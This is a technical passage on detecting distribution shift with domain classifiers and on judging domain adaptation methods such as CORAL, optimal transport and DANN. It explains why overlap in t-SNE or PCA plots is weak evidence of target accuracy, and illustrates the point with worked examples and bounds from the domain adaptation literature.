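| As observed | 23.8 days | 23.5 days |
| Twice as large | 24.4 days | 23.7 days |
| Three times as large | 27.2 days | 24.0 days |
| Four times as large | 31.4 days | 23.8 days |

At the observed size of the shift, adapting the network reduced the error by 0.3 days, while errors varied between simulation runs with a standard deviation of about 2 days. Part of the error was random noise that the simulation added, which no network could have predicted. The benefit became large only for shifts much larger than the real one. The domain classifier could not have distinguished those shifts from the real one, because it had already reached its maximum score at the observed size.

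### Significance and size

A test's p-value depends on the sample size as well as on the shift. The standard error of a domain classifier's accuracy is 0.5/√N, so 100 times as many held-out points make it ten times smaller. The smallest accuracy that counts as significant falls with it:

| Held-out points | Lowest significant accuracy (5% level) | Total variation distance this suggests |
|---|---|---|
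| 100 | 58.2% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.08% | 0.0016 |

With a million points, a test can detect a shift that changes no event's probability by more than a fraction of a percentage point. Two real datasets almost always differ by that much, because staff change, cameras age, and patients in March differ slightly from patients in February. With a large enough sample, nearly any comparison will be significant, so the analyst learns little from the result except that the sample was large.

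A non-significant result from a small sample does not prove that two datasets are similar. With 100 held-out points, a classifier whose true accuracy is 56% will usually not score significantly above chance.

The number of shuffles also limits how small a permutation p-value can be. With 999 shuffles, it cannot fall below 0.001. Lu and colleagues tested two artificial shifts of very different size, with domain classifier accuracies of 53.1% and 64.9%. Both had a permutation p-value of 0.012, the smallest value their test could produce. Because shifts of different size can have the same p-value, a report should give the accuracy and its confidence interval alongside any p-value.

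The size of a difference can be judged by comparing it with ordinary variation. When Lu and colleagues compared recordings from the same region in different weeks, with the same driving software, the domain classifier was right 53.3% of the time. Between regions in the same week, it was right 66.5% of the time. An analyst with source data from several months could compare pairs of months in the same way, and treat the target as unusual only if it differs from the source data more than those months differ from each other.

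Without such a standard, tests can flag batches that nobody has altered, as Pullu and colleagues show. They added an artificial label column to a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and altered the labels in some batches. They then used five tests to compare each batch, including its label column, with a reference sample. Three of the tests flagged at least 98% of the unaltered batches.

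They attribute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test result to columns that behave like ID numbers and to how they drew the samples, not to the sample size. An ID number that rises over time, for instance, will differ completely between an early batch and a late one. The difference is real, and a plot might show it clearly, but it has no bearing on whether a model still works. Such columns should be removed before any test or plot.

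A fast approximation to MMD worked better, with its threshold set from 29 unaltered batches instead of from a formula. For the stronger alterations, it detected 80.4% of the altered batches and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the unaltered ones. The 3.2% slightly understates the false-alarm rate, because some of those unaltered batches had also helped to set the threshold. The test could not reliably tell unaltered batches from those with the weakest alterations, which changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

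## Judging whether a transformation has closed the gap

An analyst who finds a shift can try to remove it by transforming one set to resemble the other. If the classifier must stay fixed, the analyst has to move the target inputs toward the source. If retraining is possible, the analyst can instead move the source inputs toward the target and train a new classifier on them with their existing labels. In both cases, the usual evidence of success is a pair of two-colour plots, made before and after the transformation.

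### The main transformations

The simplest transformations match means and spreads. With one feature, a target value x becomes

x′ = source mean + source standard deviation × (x − target mean) / target standard deviation

If the source has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the target has mean 70 and standard deviation 20, matching the target's mean and standard deviation to the source's changes a target value of 90 to 60. Correlation alignment (CORAL) extends this to many features by matching the whole covariance matrix. After centring both sets, it rescales one set so that every direction has variance 1, then stretches and rotates it to match the other set's variances and correlations.

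Optimal transport assigns each point a mass and finds the way to move one set's mass to the other set's positions that minimizes the total cost. Suppose the target points are at 10 and 12, the source points are at 0 and 1, and the cost is the squared distance. Moving 10 to 0 and 12 to 1 gives a total of 100 + 121 = 221, while moving 10 to 1 and 12 to 0 gives 81 + 144 = 225, so the method chooses the first plan. The Sinkhorn version splits each point's mass among several destinations, and the point then usually moves to their weighted average.

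A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns its own transformation. It has three parts, as Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, explain: a feature extractor, a label classifier, and a discriminator that tries to tell source features from target features. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label classifier to minimise

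label loss on the source − λ × discriminator's loss

while the discriminator minimises its own loss. Because of the minus sign, the features score better when the discriminator does worse. The number λ sets how much weight alignment gets relative to classifying the source correctly.

In style transfer, a network redraws the target images with the colours and textures of the source images, or the other way round. The network is often trained against a discriminator, as in DANN. The redrawing can also alter content. If a third of the source X-rays show pneumonia and hardly any of the target X-rays do, a network trained to make the two sets match may add signs of pneumonia to images of healthy lungs.

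### Drawing a fair before-and-after figure

One panel should show the source with the original target, and the other the source with the transformed target, both on the same axes. CORAL and optimal transport keep the data in the original feature space, and so does style transfer if the redrawn images go through the same encoder. The analyst can then pool equal numbers of source, original target and transformed target points and fit PCA once. For t-SNE, all three groups go into a single run.

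Features from before and after DANN adaptation can't be projected onto the same axes, because they come from two different networks and don't correspond one to one. The analyst has to project each network's features separately, with identical settings, and compare the results using a number such as the share of same-colour neighbours.

The plot should use points that were not used to fit the transformation. Suppose source and target have 512 features of variance 1, and the analyst estimates the difference between their means from 50 points each and subtracts it from the target. In a plot of those 100 points, the means will coincide exactly. But the estimate is slightly wrong in every feature, so on new points the means will typically be √(512 × 2/50), or about 4.5, apart. If the real gap was 2, the transformation has more than doubled it. Plotting the fitted points can be even more misleading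 with optimal transport, which places them on or between points of the other set.

The plot should not depend on the same quantities that the transformation adjusts. PCA uses only means and covariances. Once CORAL has made these equal, the two domains must have the same centre and spread along every PCA axis, so a PCA plot of the points used to fit CORAL shows little more than whether it was computed correctly. A neighbour test or a non-linear domain classifier, applied to held-out points, could still find a difference.

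Fixed axes can make a transformation appear to close the gap when it has only shrunk everything. Suppose the source and target centres are 5 apart and the two classes are 8 apart, and the transformation reduces these distances to 0.5 and 0.8. On the original axes, all the points now form a small blob and the colours seem to mix, but the shift is as large as before relative to the distance between the classes. Reporting both distances reveals this, as does adding a third panel that enlarges the blob.

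The figure also needs a second pair of panels coloured by class. The source labels are already available, and even 50 or 100 labelled target points, drawn as larger markers, can show whether target inputs lie among source inputs of their own class. Without these target labels, a reader cannot tell a good alignment from one that has swapped the classes.

### The evidence that overlap goes with accuracy

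*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, which is usually cited to justify these plots, reports a link between overlap and successful adaptation. That link is a correlation on a few benchmarks, and it does not establish that someone without target labels can infer accuracy from overlap.

The correlation is still plausible, because aligning features often helps. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) summarises earlier results on a common benchmark, moving from MNIST digits to MNIST-M, which combines the digits with random colour photographs. Accuracy on MNIST-M was more than 55% after training on the plain digits alone, more than 80% with unlabelled MNIST-M images added, and more than 95% with MNIST-M labels. Adaptation without target labels therefore recovered roughly half or more of the lost accuracy.

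Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, note that the same DANN paper reports a failure when adapting from MNIST to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

In *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation Methods on Aerial Datasets*, Nagananda, Taufique and colleagues (2021) tested seven adaptation methods on three pairs of aerial photograph datasets with five to nine shared classes. They present t-SNE plots from before and after adaptation for each method, and describe them as illustrating the benefits of adaptation.

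Nagananda and colleagues kept only classes that appeared in both datasets of a pair and took steps to balance the data. This reduced the risk of aligning one class with another, which favoured a link between overlap and accuracy. In two of the three dataset pairs, however, "airport" in one dataset apparently had to be matched with "airplane" in the other. A photograph of a whole airport and a photograph of one aircraft can share a label without looking alike, so a method that aligns them has learned something about how the benchmark names its classes.

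The plots are also less independent than they may appear. Every target image in an "after" plot had already helped to fit the transformation, because the researchers adapted each method to the entire unlabelled target set and then evaluated it on that same set. In one pair of datasets, they also added flipped copies of images to the smaller classes, and these copies can form tight groups on a t-SNE map regardless of adaptation.

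Two of the seven methods explicitly train the network to form clusters. One of them, Source Hypothesis Transfer (SHOT), adapts without the source data. It keeps the source classifier fixed and adjusts the features until predictions for individual target images are confident and predictions for the whole set are spread over the classes. As Nagananda and colleagues point out, this alone does not ensure that each target class is matched to the right source class. SHOT therefore adds guessed labels, based on each image's distance from the centres of the classes. If the guesses are wrong, training can still produce compact, well-separated clusters, and a reader would probably conclude from the plot that the adaptation had worked.

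The study also includes confusion matrices, which count how many images of each true class received each predicted label. These show directly whether the classes have aligned, but making one requires target labels.

### Left-handed writers and a right-handed model

The handwriting data in *Domain Adaptation for Time-Series Classification to Mitigate Covariate Shift* (Ott, Rügamer and colleagues, 2022) allow a closer comparison of plots and accuracies. The data come from a pen with motion and force sensors, and the aim was for a network trained on right-handed writers to recognise symbols written by left-handed writers. In the paper, "target" means the right-handed data on which the main network was trained. Under the usual definitions, those data are the source and the left-handed data are the target.

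The method has four steps:

1. Train one network on the right-handed writers, and another of the same design on labelled samples from a single left-handed writer.
2. For each of the 15 symbols, find a transformation that carries the left-handed writer's embeddings of that symbol onto the right-handed embeddings of the same symbol.
3. Apply all 15 transformations to each new left-handed sample, and keep the one that brings it closest to the right-handed data.
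4. Feed the result into the remaining layers of the right-handed network, which predict the symbol.

They tried several measures of closeness for the third step, and a kernel version of MMD generally worked best. The table shows average accuracy over four left-handed writers, for a small dataset of separate symbols and a larger one of symbols cut out of equations:

| Method | Separate symbols | Symbols from equations |
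|---|---|---|
| Right-handed network, no transformation | 19.2% | 33.5% |
| Sinkhorn, transformation chosen by kernel MMD | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| Sinkhorn, transformation chosen by the true label | 93.4% | 90.3% |
| CORAL, transformation chosen by kernel MMD | 6.8% | 19.6% |
| CORAL, transformation chosen by the true label | 39.8% | 30.3% |

The figures for separate symbols are imprecise because each writer supplied only 18 or 19 test samples, so one symbol changes that writer's score by more than five points. The starting point is also uncertain, because the study gives a second figure of 36.9% for separate symbols "without transformation". Sinkhorn transport improves on either figure by a wide margin.

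This method needs labelled left-handed samples, about 72 per writer for the separate symbols. An analyst with those labels could instead train a classifier on the left-handed data. When Ott and colleagues did this, the network scored 92.0% on both datasets, higher than any transformation chosen without the true label. The comparison is not exact, because the network was trained on all four writers together, while the transformations used one writer at a time. Fine-tuning the right-handed network for each writer scored only 27.5% on the separate symbols but 90.5% on the larger dataset.

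Nobody could achieve the accuracies based on the true label in practice, because choosing a transformation that way requires knowing the answer. The choice can also reveal the label to the classifier. Suppose the transformation for "7" moves any input into the middle of the right-handed sevens. The classifier would then label a random scribble as a 7 if the analyst picked that transformation. If the transformations for the other digits worked the same way, picking by the true label would give 100% accuracy on samples that contained no information. On a third dataset, of lower-case letters, Sinkhorn transport with the true label scored 100% for all nine writers, while kernel MMD scored 83.6%. These figures are best read as an upper limit on the accuracy that choosing a transformation could give.

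Even with the help of the true label, CORAL scored only 39.8%. When the choice was based on kernel MMD instead, it scored 6.8%, about the same as guessing among 15 symbols. One likely reason is the small amount of data, since each writer supplied about five training samples per symbol, and a covariance matrix for just 200 features has 20,100 distinct entries to estimate.

The study's t-SNE plot of the handwritten equations dataset shows the right-handed, left-handed and transformed left-handed data together. Ott and colleagues observe that the left-handed points lie closer to the right-handed ones after the transformation. This agrees with the rise in accuracy, but some of the closeness is inevitable because the method tries 15 transformations for each sample and keeps the one that best matches the right-handed data. In a plot coloured only by writer group, a left-handed 3 that lands among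 the right-handed 8s would look as well aligned as one that lands among the 3s. With Sinkhorn transport and kernel MMD, about 16% of the symbols in that dataset were still misclassified, and such a plot would not show these errors.

An appendix has many more t-SNE plots, but they show artificial sine waves instead of handwriting. Ott and colleagues warn that each comes from a separate t-SNE run, so even the unchanged points move from plot to plot. All of them use optimal transport, so there is no plot of the CORAL transformation that failed.

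Within those limits, the plots tend to follow accuracy. The two measures of closeness that gave the highest accuracy on the sine waves also gave plots that looked much like the plot for the best possible choice. But Sinkhorn transport, the most accurate transformation on the handwriting data, produced small clusters near the clusters they should have joined rather than inside them. A reader who insisted on overlap might have rejected it.

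### Perfect alignment with the labels reversed

Zhao and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the classifier fails completely despite complete alignment. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. The example begins as pure covariate shift because the same rule holds for both, with an input belonging to class 1 if it lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

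In one example, source inputs are spread evenly from -1 to 0 and target inputs from 1 to 2. A transformation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no test on the inputs alone could distinguish them. But class 1 occupies the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier that uses the transformed inputs is right about each point in exactly one of the two sets, so its source error and target error add up to 100%.

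The same thing happens if we leave the source alone and move only the target. Suppose a classifier trained on the source uses the boundary at −0.5:

| What happens to a target input x | Overlap with the source | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50% |
| It becomes x − 2 | Complete | 0% |
| It becomes 1 − x | Complete | 100% |

Matching the means gives x − 2. Optimal transport with squared distances gives the same map, because sliding every point by the same amount covers the source with the smallest total squared distance. These two standard methods would therefore take accuracy from 50% to zero while the plot went from complete separation to complete overlap. The mirror image, 1 − x, produces exactly the same two-colour plot, but with it the classifier labels every point correctly.

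Most real classes probably do not reverse like this, but the example shows that you cannot tell which alignment is correct from the positions of the points alone. A few labelled target points would let you check, because the wrong alignment would give all of them the wrong colour.

### Alignment when the class proportions differ

A more common failure can occur without unusual geometry. Suppose half of the source patients are healthy and half are diseased, while 90% of the target patients are healthy. A transformation aligns the two sets perfectly, and the classifier makes no mistakes on the source.

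The classifier therefore calls 50% of the source patients diseased. The aligned target inputs have the same distribution, so it also calls 50% of the target patients diseased. Only 10% of them are, so it falsely diagnoses disease in at least 40% of all target patients, whereas calling everyone healthy would be wrong for only 10%.

Optimal transport can move healthy points to diseased positions when the class proportions differ. With 1,000 points in each set, the target has 900 healthy points and the source has only 500. If each target point must take the place of a different source point, at least 400 healthy target points must move to diseased positions. A plot coloured by class would show these healthy points among the diseased ones, while a plot coloured by origin would show perfect overlap.

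When the alignment is imperfect, the share of patients that the classifier calls diseased can differ between the sets by at most the remaining total variation distance. It follows that

source error + target error ≥ difference in class share − remaining total variation distance

With a difference of 40 percentage points and a remaining distance of 0.1, the two errors must add up to at least 30%. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result with a different measure of distance. For perfect alignment in this example, their formula shows only that the total error is at least about 7%, and they acknowledge that it is not always the tightest bound.

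This problem would arise with the Mount Sinai and NIH chest X-rays, which have pneumonia rates of about 34% and 1%. If someone aligned the two sets perfectly, a classifier that made no errors at Mount Sinai would misclassify at least 33% of the NIH X-rays.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three datasets of handwritten or printed digits with somewhat different class proportions. In each of four transfers, target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. They attribute the fall to training the alignment for too long when the class proportions differ. Their experiment does not rule out other causes, but it suggests that an analyst who keeps training until the colours mix may train past the point where target accuracy is highest.

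Resampling the source to match the target's estimated class proportions before alignment removes this conflict. Sicilia and colleagues also point to a later version of DANN that reweights the data to correct for label shift. Both methods need a good estimate of the target proportions.

### When the source already covers the target

Alignment can do harm even where no adaptation was needed. Johansson and colleagues argue that, under covariate shift, a classifier can learn what it needs if the source has enough data everywhere that target inputs occur, even if the source and target densities differ.

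Suppose the source has equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, and the target has only healthy patients, drawn from the same distribution as the healthy source patients. Every target point has source points near it, and a classifier that works on healthy source patients will work on the target. But the two-colour plot looks alarming because half of the source points have no target points near them. A transformation that forced full overlap would spread the healthy target patients over both the healthy and diseased clusters, and the classifier would classify about half of them as diseased.

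A reader should look mainly for target points with no source points nearby, because the classifier has had little or no training in those regions. Source points with no target points nearby are usually harmless.

Common distance measures can miss this distinction. Johansson and colleagues compare two made-up problems. In the first, the source covers the whole target, but the densities differ. In the second, part of the target lies where the source has hardly any data. MMD is smaller for the second problem, even though that problem is harder. Their measure counts only the extra target probability where the source is sparse, and gives 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second.

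One experiment tested the idea with MNIST digits as the source, removing one digit after another from the target. The source covered the target throughout, so ordinary training on the source should have worked well. DANN got steadily worse as more digits were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

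They then kept DANN's features and fitted a new final classifier with target labels. This classifier did almost as well as a network trained on target labels throughout, so the features still contained most of the information about the digits, but the classifier fitted to the source no longer used it correctly. In their plot of the embeddings, the digits were less clearly separated when three were missing from the target than when all ten were present. A reader checking only whether source and target overlapped could have missed this weaker separation.

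Partial coverage is a problem even if a perfect alignment exists. In another of their examples, inputs are points in a square, and the label depends only on whether the point lies in the upper half. All source points are in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and all target points are in the upper-right and lower-left. Keeping only the vertical position aligns source and target perfectly, and a classifier can then label every point in both sets correctly. Keeping only the horizontal position also aligns them perfectly, but a classifier that labels every source point correctly by calling the left half "upper" is wrong about every target point.

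The source labels and the target inputs give no reason to prefer one transformation over the other, and both transformations would produce the same before-and-after plots. The analyst needs other information to know that vertical position is what matters.

It is less clear how often such failures happen outside constructed examples. Sicilia and colleagues accept both sets of objections, but note that nobody seems to know how much harm the loss of information does in practice, and they assume the harm is small in their own work. That assumption may be reasonable for benchmarks with matched classes, but it is harder to justify for a hospital whose disease rates nobody has measured.

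### Differences that survive the transformation

A plot can also show overlap when most of the difference remains. Suppose 512 independent source features each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After a transformation, each target feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The means, variances and correlations match. An axis that combines many features gives nearly the same bell curve for both sets, because sums of many independent values tend toward that shape. The PCA plot would therefore show two clouds in the same place with the same spread.

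Yet anyone could tell which domain a point came from by looking at its values, and the total variation distance is 1. Logistic regression would do no better than chance on new points, because it relies on a difference in means and the two means are equal. A decision tree would be right almost every time. To check whether a difference remains, an analyst should therefore try at least one non-linear domain classifier.

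The accuracy of DANN's built-in domain classifier is poor evidence of alignment, because training adjusts the features specifically to make that classifier fail. It may end up at 50% accuracy while a different classifier could still tell the domains apart. A better test is to freeze the features, train a new domain classifier from scratch, and score it on points not used in the adaptation.

A transformation may close less of the gap than it appears to on a plot. If a domain classifier is 99% accurate before the transformation and a new one is 90% accurate after it, the smallest total variation distance consistent with the classifier's accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.80. The colours on a t-SNE map could look much better mixed after such a change, even though most inputs are still easy to assign to their domain.

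A difference that remains after the transformation does not always need to be removed. If it comes from the markers that technicians place on X-rays, and the classifier ignores them, accuracy may already be as high as it will get. Further alignment would then not help and might start to mix the classes.

### High accuracy after fine-tuning on the target

Some studies report both alignment and high target accuracy without showing that the alignment produced the accuracy. Wang and Gu (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Domain Adversarial Learning for Cross-Domain Tea Classification Using Electronic Nose Signals*, trained a network to identify teas from the readings of ten gas sensors. The source domain contained 12 varieties of green tea. One target domain contained six classes of oolong, and the other contained jasmine tea at eight price levels.

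The researchers first trained the network to classify the green teas. They then used adversarial training to align the green tea features with those of the new tea, without using the new tea's labels. Finally, they fine-tuned the network on the same new tea samples with their labels. Average accuracy over ten runs was 99.3% for oolong and 99.4% for jasmine.

Wang and Gu were careful to test the network on new sessions, training it on measurements from the first eight days and testing it on those from the last two. The test sets were small, with 72 oolong and 96 jasmine measurements. An accuracy of 99.3% on 72 measurements is an average of half a mistake per run.

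But the high accuracy cannot be credited to the alignment alone, because the network was also trained on labelled examples of every target class. Average accuracy was still above 87% with only 40% of the target labels, but that result also depends on labels. Wang and Gu describe the method as supervised transfer.

Overlap would be hard to interpret here even on a flawless plot. The source and target have no classes in common, so a green tea that lands on top of an oolong is neither correctly nor incorrectly placed. Removing the alignment stage and retraining the network is a better way to find out whether that stage helped. Wang and Gu report that experiments of this kind confirmed that each component of the method contributed.

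## What overlap implies about accuracy

In this example, a classifier sorts inputs into two equally common classes using ten uncorrelated features, each normally distributed within each class. Only feature 3 is related to the label. Its mean is 2 in class 1 and −2 in class 0, and its variance is 1 within each class. Features 1 and 2 have variances of 25 and 16, and the other seven features have a variance of 1.

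The classifier predicts class 1 when feature 3 is positive. It misclassifies an input only when feature 3 falls more than two standard deviations from its class mean, toward the other class. That happens 2.3% of the time, so accuracy on the source is 97.7%.

Across both classes together, feature 3 has a variance of 1 + 2² = 5. The total variance is 25 + 16 + 5 + 7 = 53, and the first two principal components are features 1 and 2. A PCA plot therefore shows 41/53, or 77%, of the variance and leaves out the only feature the classifier uses.

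### One classifier in three deployments

In the first deployment, feature 1 increases by 20, or four standard deviations. A line halfway between the two clouds has 97.7% of the source on one side and 97.7% of the target on the other, so the total variation distance is 0.977 − 0.023, or about 0.95. Feature 3 and its relation to the label have not changed, and accuracy is still 97.7%.

In the second deployment, feature 3 gathers around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, while P(y|x) stays the same. This might happen if a clinic started to send a hospital only its borderline cases. The two class curves give

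P(class 1 | feature 3 = t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4t))

The classifier is therefore right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4|t|)). This probability is 99.97% at t = 2 and 73% at t = 0.25, and it averages about 67% over the new inputs.

The plot shows none of this, because features 1 and 2 are distributed as before. Fitting PCA to the pooled data does not help, because feature 3 now has a pooled variance of only about 2.5. But the shift is large in the full feature space. About 98.5% of target inputs have feature 3 between −0.61 and 0.61, compared with 7.8% of source inputs. The total variation distance is 0.91, and a good domain classifier using all ten features would be right about 95% of the time.

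In the third deployment, the inputs stay the same but the labels are reversed. This swaps the right and wrong predictions, so accuracy is 2.3%.

| Deployment | Distance on the plot | Distance in all ten features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 moves by 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 97.7% |
| Feature 3 gathers around zero | 0 | 0.91 | about 67% |
| The labels reverse | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |

Only the plot from the deployment where nothing went wrong looks alarming. The other two look the same as each other and as a plot with no shift. A test on all ten features would detect the gathering around zero, but no test on the inputs could detect the reversed labels.

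### How far accuracy can move under covariate shift

Let a(x) be the probability that the classifier is right about an input x. It depends on the classifier's prediction at x and on P(y|x). Under covariate shift neither of them changes, so a(x) is the same in the source and the target. Accuracy changes only because some inputs become more common and others rarer. With p and q as the source and target densities,

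source accuracy − target accuracy = ∫ a(x) [p(x) − q(x)] dx

Since a(x) is at most 1, the inputs that are more common in the source contribute at most the integral of p(x) − q(x) over that region, which is the total variation distance. All other inputs contribute zero or less. The same argument with source and target exchanged limits how much accuracy can rise. Therefore, under covariate shift,

|accuracy gap| ≤ total variation distance

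If the distance is 0.04, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on the source has at least 93.7% on the target.

Accuracy falls by the full distance only if the classifier is always right about the inputs that became rarer and always wrong about those that became more common. In the second deployment, the classifier is the best possible for these features, so a(x) is never below one half. That halves the largest possible drop in accuracy, from 0.91 to about 0.45, and the actual drop is 0.30.

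In the first deployment, the inequality allows accuracy to fall by up to 95 points, but the actual loss is zero. The inequality is loose because it includes the shift in feature 1, which neither the label nor the classifier depends on. An analyst who knew this could calculate the distance on feature 3 alone, find that it was zero, and correctly conclude that accuracy had not fallen.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version that also allows P(y|x) to change:

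target error ≤ source error + 2 × total variation distance + average change in P(y|x)

They average the change in P(y|x) over the source inputs and over the target inputs, and use the smaller average. The derivation above shows that the factor of 2 is unnecessary. The last term is zero under covariate shift, as Zhao and colleagues point out for a similar bound. When the labels reverse and the inputs stay the same, only the last term grows. The average change in P(y|x) is then 0.95, and accuracy falls by exactly that much.

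### Why a plot cannot certify that accuracy is safe

An analyst needs an upper bound on the total variation distance to use the inequality as a guarantee. A plot can only give a lower bound, because a projection can hide differences between the distributions.

A domain classifier has the same limitation, because it may miss part of the difference and the analyst does not know how much. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) gives a simulated example. The source has 12 features, and the target is the same except that 1% of its inputs come from a distant group. Michel and Näf trained a random forest to tell the two apart. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the forest classified about 49.9% of 20,000 inputs correctly, which suggests no difference. With a cutoff of 0.7, it assigned 75 of the 10,000 target inputs to the target but only 13 of the 10,000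 source inputs, which is a clearly significant difference. The second result suggests a total variation distance of at least about 0.006, while the true distance is just under 0.01.

A missed group of this size can lower overall accuracy only slightly. Under covariate shift, a distance of 0.01 can reduce accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the classifier is wrong about every input in the group. Those errors may still matter to the people in the group. In the ten-feature example, however, the plot misses a distance of 0.91, which allows a much larger drop in overall accuracy.

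Collecting more data does not necessarily help. As Ben-David and colleagues note, no method can accurately estimate this distance from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Suppose there are a trillion possible inputs, half assigned at random to the source and the rest to the target. The distance is 1. But in samples of 1,000 from each half, almost certainly no input occurs twice, and the samples look just like two samples from the same distribution.

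In real data, a new scanner or a new group of patients usually leaves a pattern that a domain classifier can learn, so failing to find one is some evidence that the distance between the training and new distributions is small. But no calculation from the domain classifier's accuracy can guarantee that it is.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Total variation distance counts every difference between two distributions, including those that could not affect the classifier. Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a divergence tied to a family of classifiers, such as all the linear ones. Two classifiers in the family will disagree about some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. Let D be the largest difference between these two shares for any pair in the family. (They define their divergence as twice this, and then halve it in the bound.) Leaving aside an allowance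 for sample size, their result for every classifier in the family is

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest total that any single classifier in the family can achieve when we add its source error and its target error. Call the classifier that achieves it the best joint classifier. The proof compares our own classifier with this one:

1. Our classifier's target error is at most the best joint classifier's target error plus the share of target inputs on which the two disagree.
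2. That share is at most D larger than the share of source inputs on which they disagree.
3. The share of source inputs on which they disagree is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound. For the three deployments, with the family of classifiers that cut feature 3 at a single point, the terms are:

| Deployment | Source error | D | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
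|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 moves by 20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Feature 3 gathers around zero | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| The labels reverse | 0.02 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The bound now gives a useful guarantee for the first deployment because no classifier in this family uses feature 1. The other two bounds exceed 1, so they guarantee nothing.

D and the guarantee depend heavily on the choice of family. If the family contains every linear classifier on all ten features, some pairs of its classifiers disagree about the region into which feature 1 has moved. D for the first deployment then rises to 0.95 and the guarantee disappears, although the classifier in use is the same.

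Source error is easy to measure because the source data has labels. A plot of inputs can provide information only about D, and it can be misleading about D too. The source and target points separate in the first deployment's plot although D is zero for the smaller family, and they overlap in the second's although D is 0.91.

A guarantee needs an upper bound on D, but a domain classifier from the same family gives a lower bound, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge. They add that an upper bound is intractable to compute for linear classifiers. In their experiments with Amazon product reviews, they used the lower bound anyway and found that it correlated well with the loss in accuracy.

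The allowance for sample size is also large. For linear classifiers on ten features, with 1,000 unlabelled inputs from each set and 95% confidence, Ben-David and colleagues' formula adds about 1.65 to the bound. Reducing this allowance to 0.05 would take more than two million inputs from each set. They say that their own datasets were much too small for the bound to give meaningful numbers. The bound is mainly useful for showing which quantities matter.

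λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data, because it includes an error on the target. Ben-David and colleagues remark that someone with enough labelled target data to estimate it well would not need to adapt a source classifier. For the product reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible. This was reasonable, since praise for a book and praise for a saucepan use many of the same words, so a single classifier could probably handle both. But this reasoning depends on knowing how people write reviews, which a plot of the reviews could not have shown.

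Under covariate shift, λ can be large even though the same labelling rule applies in both places. In the second deployment, λ is 0.35 because the labels near zero are close to random, so no classifier can predict them well.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, construct a more extreme case with no randomness. Of 2,000 points on a line, the odd-numbered ones are the source and all belong to class 0, while the even-numbered ones are the target and all belong to class 1. P(y|x) has not changed, since no point has two labels. Any interval contains almost the same share of the source as of the target, so D is only 0.001 for classifiers with a single cutoff, and a two-colour plot would look perfectly mixed. But a single-cutoff classifier with no errors on the source is wrong about at least 99.9% of the target, and λ is 0.999.

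They prove that this failure is general. Without labelled target data, neither covariate shift with a small divergence nor covariate shift with a small λ guarantees success for any learning algorithm.

Johansson and colleagues prove that limiting classifiers to a transformed version of the inputs can reduce the divergence but can never reduce λ. The transformation can also increase λ, as in the earlier example, where alignment reversed the labels and λ rose from 0 to 1. *DIRL* (Tanwani, 2020) describes the same danger for robots trained in simulation, where perfect alignment can mix simulated apples with real oranges.

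### When overlap is good evidence

Overlap is good evidence that accuracy will hold up if three conditions are met:

1. P(y|x) is the same in the source and the target.
2. The features include everything relevant that the label depends on.
3. The analyst has tested for overlap in the full feature space, not just on the plot.

Whether P(y|x) is unchanged depends on how the data arose. An analyst can check who assigned the labels, what criteria they used, and whether the disease looks different in the new population. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends stating which kind of shift is assumed for a deployment before relying on source data. It argues that if inputs and labels can change together in any way, only labelled target data can supply the missing information.

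Even a careful guarantee can fail if it wrongly assumes covariate shift. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) tested an upper limit on target error that relies on this assumption. The paper reports that the limit failed on data with label shift, and that the failures increased with the size of the shift.

The condition about features matters because P(y|x) can stay the same for the original inputs and still change for an embedding. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray indicates disease in 10% of younger patients who have it and 60% of older ones, at both hospitals. Among patients with the shadow, 80% are younger at the source hospital and 20% at the target. If the embedding records the shadow but not age, the chance of disease given the shadow is

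- source: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%
- target: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%

If the shadow is equally common at both hospitals, the embeddings can overlap perfectly in every dimension, not just on the plot. Yet a classifier that calls these patients healthy is right for 80% of them at the source and 50% at the target. More generally, Johansson and colleagues point out that P(y|x) is guaranteed to be preserved under a transformation only if the transformation is invertible, meaning that the original input can be recovered from the result. In practice, the transformation only needs to keep the information that the label depends on. Checking for overlap in a network's last layer is therefore risky, because training may have discarded some of that information.

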